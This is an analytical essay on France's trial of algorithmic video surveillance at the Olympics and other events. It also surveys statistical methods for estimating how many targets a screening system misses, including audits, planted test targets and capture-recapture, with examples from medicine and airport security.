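A French law of May 2023 allowed police, transport companies and towns to run software on live footage from large sporting, recreational and cultural events. The software could look for eight things: people or vehicles in a forbidden zone, movement in the wrong direction, overcrowding, sudden crowd movements, abandoned objects, guns, fires and people who had fallen. The law also set up an evaluation committee, the Comité d'évaluation. Its report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), covers use by the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris metro operator RATP and the town of Cannes. Cannes used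 software from Videtics, and the others used software from Wintics.

SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them, so the case for such software is easy to see. When the software raised an alert, a member of staff looked at the footage and decided whether to act. The alert gave the type of event but did not mark it on the image. RATP would have liked a mark, but SNCF preferred its staff to examine the whole image without being influenced. SNCF's concern is reasonable, since marks often lead people to miss what the machine has not marked.

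### Results for each kind of event

| Event | User and period | Alerts | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 79% |
| Intrusion | SNCF, 56 days of use | 893 | 74% |
| Wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 100% |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 88% |
| Crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 90% |
| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 100% |
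| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 22% |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, 56 days of use | 629 | 33% |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 57% |

The last column is the positive predictive value, which does not show how many events the software caught.

The Comité d'évaluation judged the software broadly satisfactory for intrusions, wrong-way movement and crowd density. An intrusion is a simple target because a person is either inside or outside a zone marked on the image. For wrong-way movement, committee members saw a single step in the wrong direction set off an alert. The main difficulty was the camera view. A flat image has no depth, so the head and torso of someone standing safely on a platform can appear to be over the track. Shadows, reflections, moving branches, animals and insects also caused false alarms. Dense crowds caused misses by hiding people who were inside the zone.

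Abandoned objects were much harder for the software to identify. During the Olympics, 168 of SNCF's 270 abandoned-object alerts were false. Station furniture caused 94 of the false alerts, and puddles, reflections and lighting caused 35. Another 81 alerts were correct but were for cleaning equipment, which left 21 that SNCF considered relevant. The software also flagged people who were sitting or standing still, including homeless people, as abandoned objects.

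The misses had a more basic cause, the software's inability to identify people. If a traveller walks away from a bag and a stranger stops next to it, the software no longer classes the bag as abandoned. Detection usually worked when the area around the object was completely empty, which is rare in a busy station. The bag and the stranger both look ordinary, so recognising the target depends on knowing who left and when, which the software does not record.

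Only Cannes tested gun detection. During the film festival in May 2024, outstretched arms and people scratching their noses set off false alarms, while the software missed some guns that police officers were legally carrying, particularly those held close to the body. A gun in that position is an atypical target, and high-mounted cameras made it harder to see. At the Christmas market, Cannes used lower cameras and better settings, and the software detected the guns of soldiers on patrol. It also flagged toy guns and a blunt katana won at a fairground stall, which police went to inspect. Bag straps and pushchairs still caused false alarms. Better settings cannot help the software detect a concealed gun, because the gun isn't visible in the image.

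Fire and fall detection failed almost completely. The software flagged car headlights, emergency beacons, illuminated signs and fountains at sunset as fires. It could not tell people who had fallen from people who had chosen to lie down, and in Cannes it once flagged the pavement. The Paris police tried fall detection during setup, then dropped it. The table shows four correct fire alerts out of seven, which are too few to outweigh these failures.

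Some failures came from changed conditions or mistakes. The Paris users set up their cameras in fine weather, then had to switch some off when it rained heavily at the start of the Games. At the Nice–Cannes marathon, the software had the permitted direction of travel reversed, and the supplier corrected it only after the race.

### Correct alerts that were of no use

The Comité d’évaluation distinguishes two kinds of false alarm. A technical false alarm is a software error. An operational false alarm is correct by the software's settings but of no interest to anyone, such as an alert about a maintenance worker on the track. RATP recorded 2,085 alerts during the Olympics, of which 1,569 were technically correct and 516 were false. Only 14 of the 2,085, or about one in 150, were operationally relevant.

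More accurate software would barely improve that figure. If it had made no technical errors, 14 of 1,569 alerts would have been relevant, which is still under 1%. The software detects people entering forbidden zones, which happens all the time, but staff care about the very few who are in danger or mean harm.

At the Cannes festival, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms in 13 days, or about one every 30 seconds, day and night, with a single police officer on each shift to review them. The officers dealt with 25,639 alarms, none of which required anyone to go and look, and left nearly a third unexamined. Even if the software had flagged a real gun, there would have been a substantial chance that no officer saw the alarm. Leaving alarms unexamined is a failure of human handling, but the software's false alarms caused it.

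Few alerts led to action. The committee credits the software with one intervention by the Paris police and seven by SNCF, three of them before the Olympics. It attributes this largely to the exceptional number of police and other staff on site, who usually saw trouble for themselves. The Paris police case occurred on a large, unpatrolled island near the rowing venue at Vaires-sur-Marne. Dumortier (2026), a legal adviser to France's human rights commission, notes that members of parliament agreed with the committee that the software had not contributed significantly to the security of the Games.

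The software's low usefulness at a heavily policed event is therefore weak evidence of how useful it would be on a quiet railway line at night. SNCF also chose not to use it in stations where nobody could have responded in time. That was sensible, but it meant the trial left out some of the places with the fewest people watching.

### How users quietened the system

The French users responded to false alarms by choosing stricter settings. After the festival, Cannes raised the threshold for alerts to lighten the officers' workload, and both managers and officers described the change as decisive. RATP set the speed for a "crowd movement" so high that the software reported none throughout the Olympics. Several users set a high threshold for crowd density, such as more than ten people at over five per square metre. According to the Comité d'évaluation, this explains why Cannes received no density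 alerts during the festival.

If there are no alerts at such settings, there may have been no dangerous crowding, or there may have been some that fell just short of the threshold. The committee therefore says that the quality of crowd movement detection is hard to judge. Its approval of density detection also needs some caution, because although SNCF reported that 100% of its density alerts during the Olympics were correct, there were only five, and a strict threshold makes a high figure easy to achieve.

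Settings other than thresholds could also cause misses. Users could set a minimum delay between two alerts from the same camera, so that one event did not trigger dozens. If the delay was too long, a second, more serious event could pass without an alert. RATP cut its delay to 30 seconds for this reason. Users could also limit analysis to hours when someone was available to respond. SNCF staffed its system from 6.30 a.m. to 2 a.m., although the transport companies find that most intrusions onto tracks happen at night.

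The quieter settings may still have been justified. Nobody can use a system that raises an alarm every 30 seconds, and the Cannes software seems to have become better at detecting guns in the same period. But although users could count the alerts they had eliminated, they had almost no information about how many events the system missed as a result.

### The misses that nobody counted

Counting misses requires someone to watch the same footage independently and compare results. The Comité d’évaluation repeatedly asked for this check on at least a sample of footage, but only some users did it, and only occasionally. It also wanted staff to stage events, such as leaving a bag or walking into a forbidden zone, to see whether the software would respond.

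SNCF searched its incident reports for events that the software should have caught and found none on the relevant cameras and dates. This is somewhat reassuring, but incident reports contain only what people noticed. SNCF also looked into the crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024. None of the cameras with density detection had a view of it. This would not count as a miss in the software's statistics, because no overcrowding appeared in its images, but a security manager relying on the system would have received no warning.

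At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software detected two police patrols that had walked into a forbidden zone. The police did not check whether it had missed any others until the committee asked them to, and they then found that there had been only two that day. This is one of the very few measurements of sensitivity in the trial, but software that detects only half of all intruders would still detect two out of two a quarter of the time.

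Live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passing faces with a police watchlist, raises the same difficulty if a force publishes only its false alerts. Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a camera, 50 of whom are on the watchlist. The system wrongly flags ten people, so the force can report a false alert rate of 0.01%. That rate would be the same whether the system had recognised 45 of the 50 wanted people or only five. Arrest figures don't show how many wanted people walked past unflagged either. To measure how often the system misses people, the force would have to add some people's faces to the list, have them walk past the camera and count how many the system recognised.

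The trial also produced an example of an unexpected target. On three nights in a row during the Olympics, something damaged fibre-optic cables near the Château de Vincennes. The police considered using the software to detect people approaching the cables, but the law did not clearly allow it and the paperwork would have taken too long. Staff watched the recordings instead and found that a marten had caused the damage. The software might have raised an alert, since it flagged animals as intruders elsewhere, but none of its eight categories covered an animal damaging cables.

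### Where the French programme stands now

The trial was due to end in March 2025. The French Senate concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify making the system permanent or abandoning it, but saw reasons to continue, including the unanimous support of the four users. In April 2025, France's Constitutional Council ruled that one attempt to extend the trial was unrelated to the transport security bill that contained it, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) recounts. Parliament later extended the trial to 2027 in connection with the 2030 Winter Olympics.

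A broader security law, known as RIPOST, followed in July 2026. The Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). Article 50 extends the trial to 2030 and lets the authorities use the software around buildings and public places particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, as well as at events, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). Each authorisation can last three months, and the authorities can renew it while the threat persists. As of September 2026, the government had not published the list of places, and it was unclear whether the evaluation committee would continue its work.

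Longer use should give staff more time to learn how to adjust the settings. The committee found that this learning improved results, and that events lasting a few days were too short for it. But targets will probably be rarer at permanent sites than at crowded events, so a smaller share of alarms will be real and there will be more pressure to raise the threshold.

### What European law asks of human overseers

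Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system. The article names automation bias as something overseers should remain aware of.

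A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate, so the rule may not bind some of the main users. It does not cover the French software, which does not identify people, though RATP's staff checked doubtful alerts in pairs anyway.

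Under the Act as passed, most high-risk duties start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so an operator needs to check which date applies to its system.

Most of these duties deal with false alarms. An overseer can disregard an alert or reverse a match because it is on the screen, but a miss produces nothing to disregard or reverse. A warning about automation bias is little help to a camera operator when the software raises no alert on one of 300 video streams. The two-person rule can even increase misses, as serial review does, because one checker's mistake is enough to discard a true match. Protecting innocent people from arrest may justify these extra misses.

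The duty to understand a system's limitations and watch for unexpected performance could cover misses, since nobody can properly understand a gun detector's limits without knowing which guns it fails to detect. But Article 14 does not require overseers to measure misses. The French users faced a similar gap, which an official committee asked them to fill.

The RIPOST law shows the same tendency in its rules for another experiment, in which software looks for vehicle movements that may indicate organised crime or theft. Under the final text from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, the software may only draw attention to a vehicle, and its output cannot by itself justify a decision about a person. These rules protect people against false alarms. The law also requires an evaluation of the software's effectiveness, including statistics on how much data it collected, how many movements it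 detected and how many investigations followed. It does not specifically require the number of criminal journeys the software missed. An evaluator could include an estimate of that number, but could meet the listed requirements without one.

### The cost of lower thresholds

Lowering the threshold is the obvious way to catch more rare targets, but the main objection is that it puts more innocent people under suspicion. In the earlier example of a million cases, raising the screen's sensitivity from 90% to 95% also raises the false alarm rate among harmless cases from 5% to 10%, assuming the scores of targets and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width. The screen would find 50 more of the thousand targets and flag about 50,000 more innocent people, or roughly a thousand for each extra target.

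The harm false alarms do depends on what happens after an alert. In the French trial, a member of staff usually glanced at the footage and dismissed the alert, and the person on camera never knew. The Comité d'évaluation concluded that the trial, as it stood, did not infringe civil liberties in its design or use. The same number of false alarms would do far more harm if each one sent armed officers to search somebody. A lower alert threshold is therefore easier to defend when staff check each alert carefully before any contact with the public. But careful checks take time, and the officers in Cannes could not keep up with the alarms they already had.

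La Quadrature du Net objects to the surveillance of public behaviour itself, not only to where the threshold lies, so error rates cannot settle its objection. It argues that France is normalising this surveillance in small steps, each of which the government presents as an experiment, and that the authorities interpret "risk" so broadly that it has covered Taylor Swift concerts and football matches. On this view, a more accurate system could make matters worse by making permanent monitoring easier to justify.

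According to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, systems without sufficient auditing could lead the authorities to treat people differently in public spaces without any explicit legal basis. The trial supports this concern, since the software sometimes flagged homeless people as abandoned objects. If SNCF lowered the threshold to catch more abandoned bags, it would probably also send staff more often to people who were sitting in a station only because they had nowhere else to go.

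## Finding out what a system has missed

Checking an alarm can show that it was false, but a miss usually goes unnoticed until a missed tumour causes symptoms or somebody uses a missed weapon. Some misses are never discovered, such as a pocket knife that a passenger accidentally carries onto a plane and never takes out. To estimate how many targets a screen misses, overseers therefore have to check cleared cases, plant test targets or compare the results of two screens.

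### Verification bias

An organisation that checks only flagged cases will always measure a sensitivity of 100%, because it never finds the cases its screen missed. This is the extreme form of verification bias, which arises when the screening result affects how likely a case is to get a definitive check.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 patients, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. The scan looks normal in the other 400, and 40 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

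But the 40 biopsies represent 400 patients. If the other 360 have cancer at the same rate, the scan missed 50 cancers instead of 5. Scaling up the abnormal group in the same way gives about 67 cancers caught. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

This correction depends heavily on a few patients. The corrected sensitivity would have been 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers cite a real study of a self-administered swab test for cervical cancer, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because doctors found no disease among the women they examined who had negative swabs. Finding disease in one of those women would have cut the figure to 70%.

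The correction also assumes that doctors chose whom to check based only on the scan result. In *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Arifin and Yusof (2025) apply several corrections to data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, only 471 of whom also had the definitive test. The uncorrected sensitivity was 97.5%. It fell to 82% under that assumption, and to 71% under a model in which the disease itself could also influence who was tested. The two corrected figures differ only because they rest on different assumptions about the patients who did not have the definitive test.

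A subtler problem arises when every case gets a check but flagged cases get a better one. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, this can make both sensitivity and specificity look too high. A security service would have this problem if it sent someone to the scene of every alert but checked cleared cases only by replaying the footage.

### Random audits and the rule of three

Choosing cleared cases at random removes the need to guess why some cases got a check and others did not. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, recommend reviewing every flagged case and a random sample of the cleared ones, then scaling up:

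estimated misses = misses found in the sample × (cases cleared / cases sampled)

estimated sensitivity = targets flagged / (targets flagged + estimated misses)

In their simulations, pooling the reviewed cases without scaling up overstated sensitivity by 13 percentage points on average. Scaling up removed nearly all of that bias, but individual estimates could still be far off. Tang and colleagues also tested the method on an algorithm that searches hospital records for breast cancer recurrences. Reviewers had read every patient's chart, so the researchers knew the algorithm's true sensitivity was 63% for recurrences within three years. It had missed about 40 recurrences among the roughly 2,370 patients it cleared. A random sample of 125 of those patients contains about two of these missed recurrences on average, and each counts as 19 when scaled up. Over 500 repeated samples, the estimated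 sensitivity was typically off by about 14 percentage points.

Recurrence affected 4% of those patients. For much rarer targets, a random sample of cleared cases will usually contain no misses, and finding none proves little. If a share q of the cleared cases are misses, the chance that n random cleared cases include none is (1 − q)^n, or about e^(−nq), which falls to 5% when nq is 3. By this "rule of three", an auditor who checks n random cleared cases and finds no misses can be 95% confident that misses make up less than 3/n of the cleared cases.

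If a target has a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 and a screen has a sensitivity of 90%, a million cases contain 100 targets and the screen misses 10 of them, so about one cleared case in 100,000 is a miss. An auditor who checks 3,000 cleared cases and finds no targets can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate among cleared cases is below 1 in 1,000. That limit is ten times the prevalence, so even a screen that never flagged anything would meet it.

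The table shows what larger audits could establish if they found no misses.

| Cleared cases audited | Upper limit on the share that are misses | Sensitivity this supports | Chance that a screen with 90% sensitivity gets this clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | None | 97% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Barely above 0% | 74% |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | At least 50% | 55% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | At least 90% | 5% |

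An audit of 60,000 cases would take 500 hours at 30 seconds a case, and a good screen would still have only a 55% chance of producing the clean result. The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises every target, which is unlikely when targets are so rare. An auditor who recognises 70% of targets learns only as much from 60,000 cases as a perfect auditor would from 42,000.

Random audits are much more practical for common targets. If one case in 50 is a target and the screen catches half of them, about one cleared case in 100 is a miss. An audit of 300 cleared cases then has a 95% chance of finding at least one miss.

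### Sampling by score, and the misses it neglects

Auditors can find more misses with the same effort by concentrating on cleared cases with high scores. To avoid bias, they weight each case they pick by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a case with a 1 in 10 chance counts as 10 and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as 1,000.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined this weighting with dividing the cases into groups. They used the method to estimate the error rate of a program that misreads about 1% of handwritten digits. With 100 checked cases, the average squared error of the estimate was about a ninth of that from random sampling. A simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) drew equal numbers of cases from ten groups, and the spread of its sensitivity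 estimates fell from 0.034 to 0.014.

These gains depend on how well the scores predict the errors. On a small breast cancer data set, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro found that weighting by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling. Tang and colleagues tried a cautious version that starts with a random sample and concentrates on particular score ranges only if the first results suggest this will help. It reduced the error by about 4% in simulations where scores strongly predicted the misses, but gave no consistent benefit on the cancer records.

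The main danger is a confident miss, a target that the screen scores as thoroughly harmless. Suppose a screen clears 100,000 cases and misses 58 targets. Eight of them are among the 1,000 cases just below the threshold, and 50 are among the 99,000 with low scores. An auditor checks all 1,000 cases near the threshold and a random 1,000 of the rest. She finds the eight, but has a 60% chance of finding none of the 50, in which case she would report 8 misses instead of 58. If she does find one, it counts as 99 because she sampled one in 99 of the low-scoring cases, and her estimate jumps to 107. The estimates would average 58 over many audits, but an operator may run only one.

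When a screening system confidently rejects a real target, that target is likely to be atypical, since the system tends to give low scores to things that don't resemble its training examples. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) notes that neural networks' scores are often poorly calibrated, particularly for rare categories. An audit guided by the scores therefore puts the least effort into the cases where the scores may be most wrong. Including a substantial random sample of low-scoring cases reduces this problem, but the audit then saves less work.

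Social media companies could use the same methods to measure how much banned content their software misses. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires them to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation, but does not define accuracy. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) warn that a company could choose whichever measure makes its software look best, such as overall accuracy, which can be high even for software that removes nothing. They argue that companies should report sensitivity and positive predictive value, and show in a study of Reddit comments that score-based sampling makes estimating sensitivity feasible.

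### Inserted test targets

An operator who plants the targets knows where they are and can count the misses. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, a practice called threat image projection. Many airports use the results to grade staff. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that under EU rules, screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

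Planted targets provide far more information per case than audits. If a screen catches all 59 of 59 planted targets, its operator can be 95% confident that its sensitivity for such targets is at least 95%, because a screen with a sensitivity of 95% or lower would catch all 59 less than 5% of the time (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048). At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, an auditor would have to check about 600,000 cleared cases without finding a miss to support the same claim. If the screen misses one planted target, the operator needs 92 catches out of 93 to reach the same confidence.

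The result applies only to the kinds of target the operator planted, so a test with 59 handguns doesn't measure how well a system detects gas cans. If the 59 tests cover ten kinds of weapon, there are about six of each, and catching all six of one kind supports a sensitivity of only 61% for that kind. Testing all ten kinds to the 95% standard would take 590 images. Variety matters even more for machines than for people, because a fixed classifier gives the same image the same score every time, so 59 copies of one image count as one test.

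Test targets must also look real. At one European airport, screeners caught 88% of the inserted threats. But 51 of them rated a sample of the images and judged about a third to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common when the software added a weapon to loose items in a tray than to a bag. If screeners caught every unrealistic weapon because it looked fake, their detection rate for the realistic ones would be about 82%. Software could likewise learn to recognise traces of image editing. Staged events, such as the abandoned bags that the French evaluators wanted staff to leave in stations, avoid editing flaws but take more work.

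### Probe trials and false feedback

Planting targets to test people also changes how they search. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether this could help people find rare targets. Students searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays, called probes, that all contained a T. After each probe, the researchers circled the T and told the student it had been there. Students found more of the Ts in the original 250 displays with probes than without them.

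In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every probe contained the same target letter, they became better at finding that letter but not the other.

Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested why. Students found 76% of targets when probes were inserted and 68% when they were not. With probes, they did not look at significantly more items before giving up, but they looked first at items that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the probes. The share of targets they never looked at fell from 18% to 13%. An airport whose probes are mostly guns may therefore train its screeners to look for gun-like shapes, and its test results will overstate how well they find anything else.

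In a fourth experiment, probes worked even when students got no feedback on them, so Becker and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to targets seeming more common. This effect would be hard to reproduce in practice. The 50 probes in the first experiment raised prevalence from 10% to 25%, but a hospital starting at 1% would have to add about 320 test images to every 1,000 real ones to reach 25%.

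The probes caused no measurable rise in false alarms, which stayed at around 2% or below in the three experiments with reported rates. But hardly anyone mistakes an L for a T, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge that harder searches would leave more room for false alarms. Their results do not show how many the same method would cause in mammography. The probes also added time, since students took about a quarter of a second longer to declare an ordinary display empty in the first experiment and had 50 extra displays to search.

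False feedback has a clearer drawback. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained an added cancer. After each block of images, the researchers told one group, whatever its real results, that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. This group missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback, but raised more false alarms. Their d′ did not change significantly, but their criterion became looser. Telling another group that they were doing better than average made no difference.

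Kunar and colleagues then told a new group that both their misses and their false alarms were worse than average, hoping to reduce both. False alarms rose, and misses did not fall significantly. Using such feedback in a hospital would also mean deceiving staff, who might stop believing accurate feedback once they found out.

An honest message worked better. People who read a passage about the medical importance of the task missed fewer cancers than people who read a neutral one, with no significant rise in false alarms. With only 20 people in each group, though, a small rise could easily have gone undetected. The readers were also volunteers, and the message may help radiologists less because they already know why finding cancer matters.

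### Estimating misses from two screens

When two screens examine the same cases, the overlap between their results gives an estimate of how many targets both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals such as fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that screen A finds 80 targets, screen B finds 70, and 60 of these are the same. Together they have found 90 different targets. B found 60 of A's 80 targets, or 75%. If B is equally good at finding the targets that A missed, its 70 finds are 75% of all the targets, so the total is 70 / 0.75, or about 93. Both screens have then missed about 3. In general,

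estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

The method requires checking flagged cases to remove false alarms, but not auditing cleared ones. However, it assumes that the two screens miss targets independently, which is usually untrue because some targets are hard for everyone. The targets that A finds are then easier than average, so B finds a larger share of them than of the rest, and the formula underestimates the total number of targets.

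The error can be large. If there were really 120 targets in this example, both screens would have missed the same 30, but the counts would still be 80, 70 and 60, and the estimate would still be 3. The correlation between the screens' misses would be about 0.48, close to the values of about 0.5 in the breast screening studies.

The Seoul study of breast cancer survivors by Jung and colleagues allows a check of capture-recapture against real data. The AI found 271 cancers and the radiologists found 243, including 205 that both found. Capture-recapture would estimate a total of 321 cancers, with 12 missed by both, but the actual number missed by both was 145.

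An operator cannot detect this error from the two screens' results, because independent misses among 93 targets and correlated misses among 120 produce the same counts. The estimate is best treated as a minimum when the misses are likely to overlap. It is more reliable if the second screen uses different evidence, such as door sensors to check a camera system, and if neither screen's operators see the other's results. A third screen would give some information about the overlap, but it could not reveal targets that none of the three can detect.

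### Which failures each method can reveal

The best method depends on why the screen misses its targets.

| Method | Rare but familiar targets | Targets lost among too many items or alarms | Atypical targets | Unexpected targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Only with a very large sample | Yes, if auditors have more time per case | Yes, but each kind needs a large sample | Yes, if auditors report anything important |
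| Audit weighted by score | Yes, if the misses score close to the threshold | Partly | Poorly, if they score low | Poorly |
| Inserted targets | Yes, with few tests | Yes, if tests also take place at the busiest times | Only the kinds inserted | Only things that somebody thought to insert |
| Two screens | Yes, if misses are nearly independent | Only if the second is less overloaded | Only if at least one can detect them | Only if one has a broader task |

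When staff have more alarms than they can examine, auditors should treat the unopened alarms as cleared cases. The police officers in Cannes left nearly a third of their alarms unexamined, and an audit that sampled only the footage without an alarm would have missed any real gun among them. In a test with inserted targets, a target should count as caught only if a member of staff responds in time.

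For atypical targets, the most efficient approach is to insert examples of each kind people can name and reserve random audits for the rest. Most audits will still miss a rare kind. If it makes up one in 25 targets, and one in 10,000 cases contains a target, only one case in 250,000 contains the rare kind.

Of these methods, only random audits can find an unexpected target without somebody first imagining it or building a screen that reports it. The auditors need an open question, such as whether anything in the case deserves attention, because an auditor with a checklist of guns and knives will probably overlook the same things as the screen. Inserting a gorilla can test whether people or models notice things outside their task, but not whether they would notice the particular thing nobody has thought of.

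Methods that rely on recorded data cannot reveal a target that left no trace in it. Audits of mammograms will not find a cancer that the X-ray did not show, and audits of the SNCF footage could not have found the crowding at the Gare de Lyon, which was outside the view of every camera with density detection. An audit also cannot count a harm that nobody yet recognises as one. For example, the software and every auditor may classify an intruder's new technique as routine maintenance. Later outcomes, such as cancer diagnoses, thefts and complaints, can expose some of these misses, but only if somebody traces the harm back to the case that the screening system cleared.
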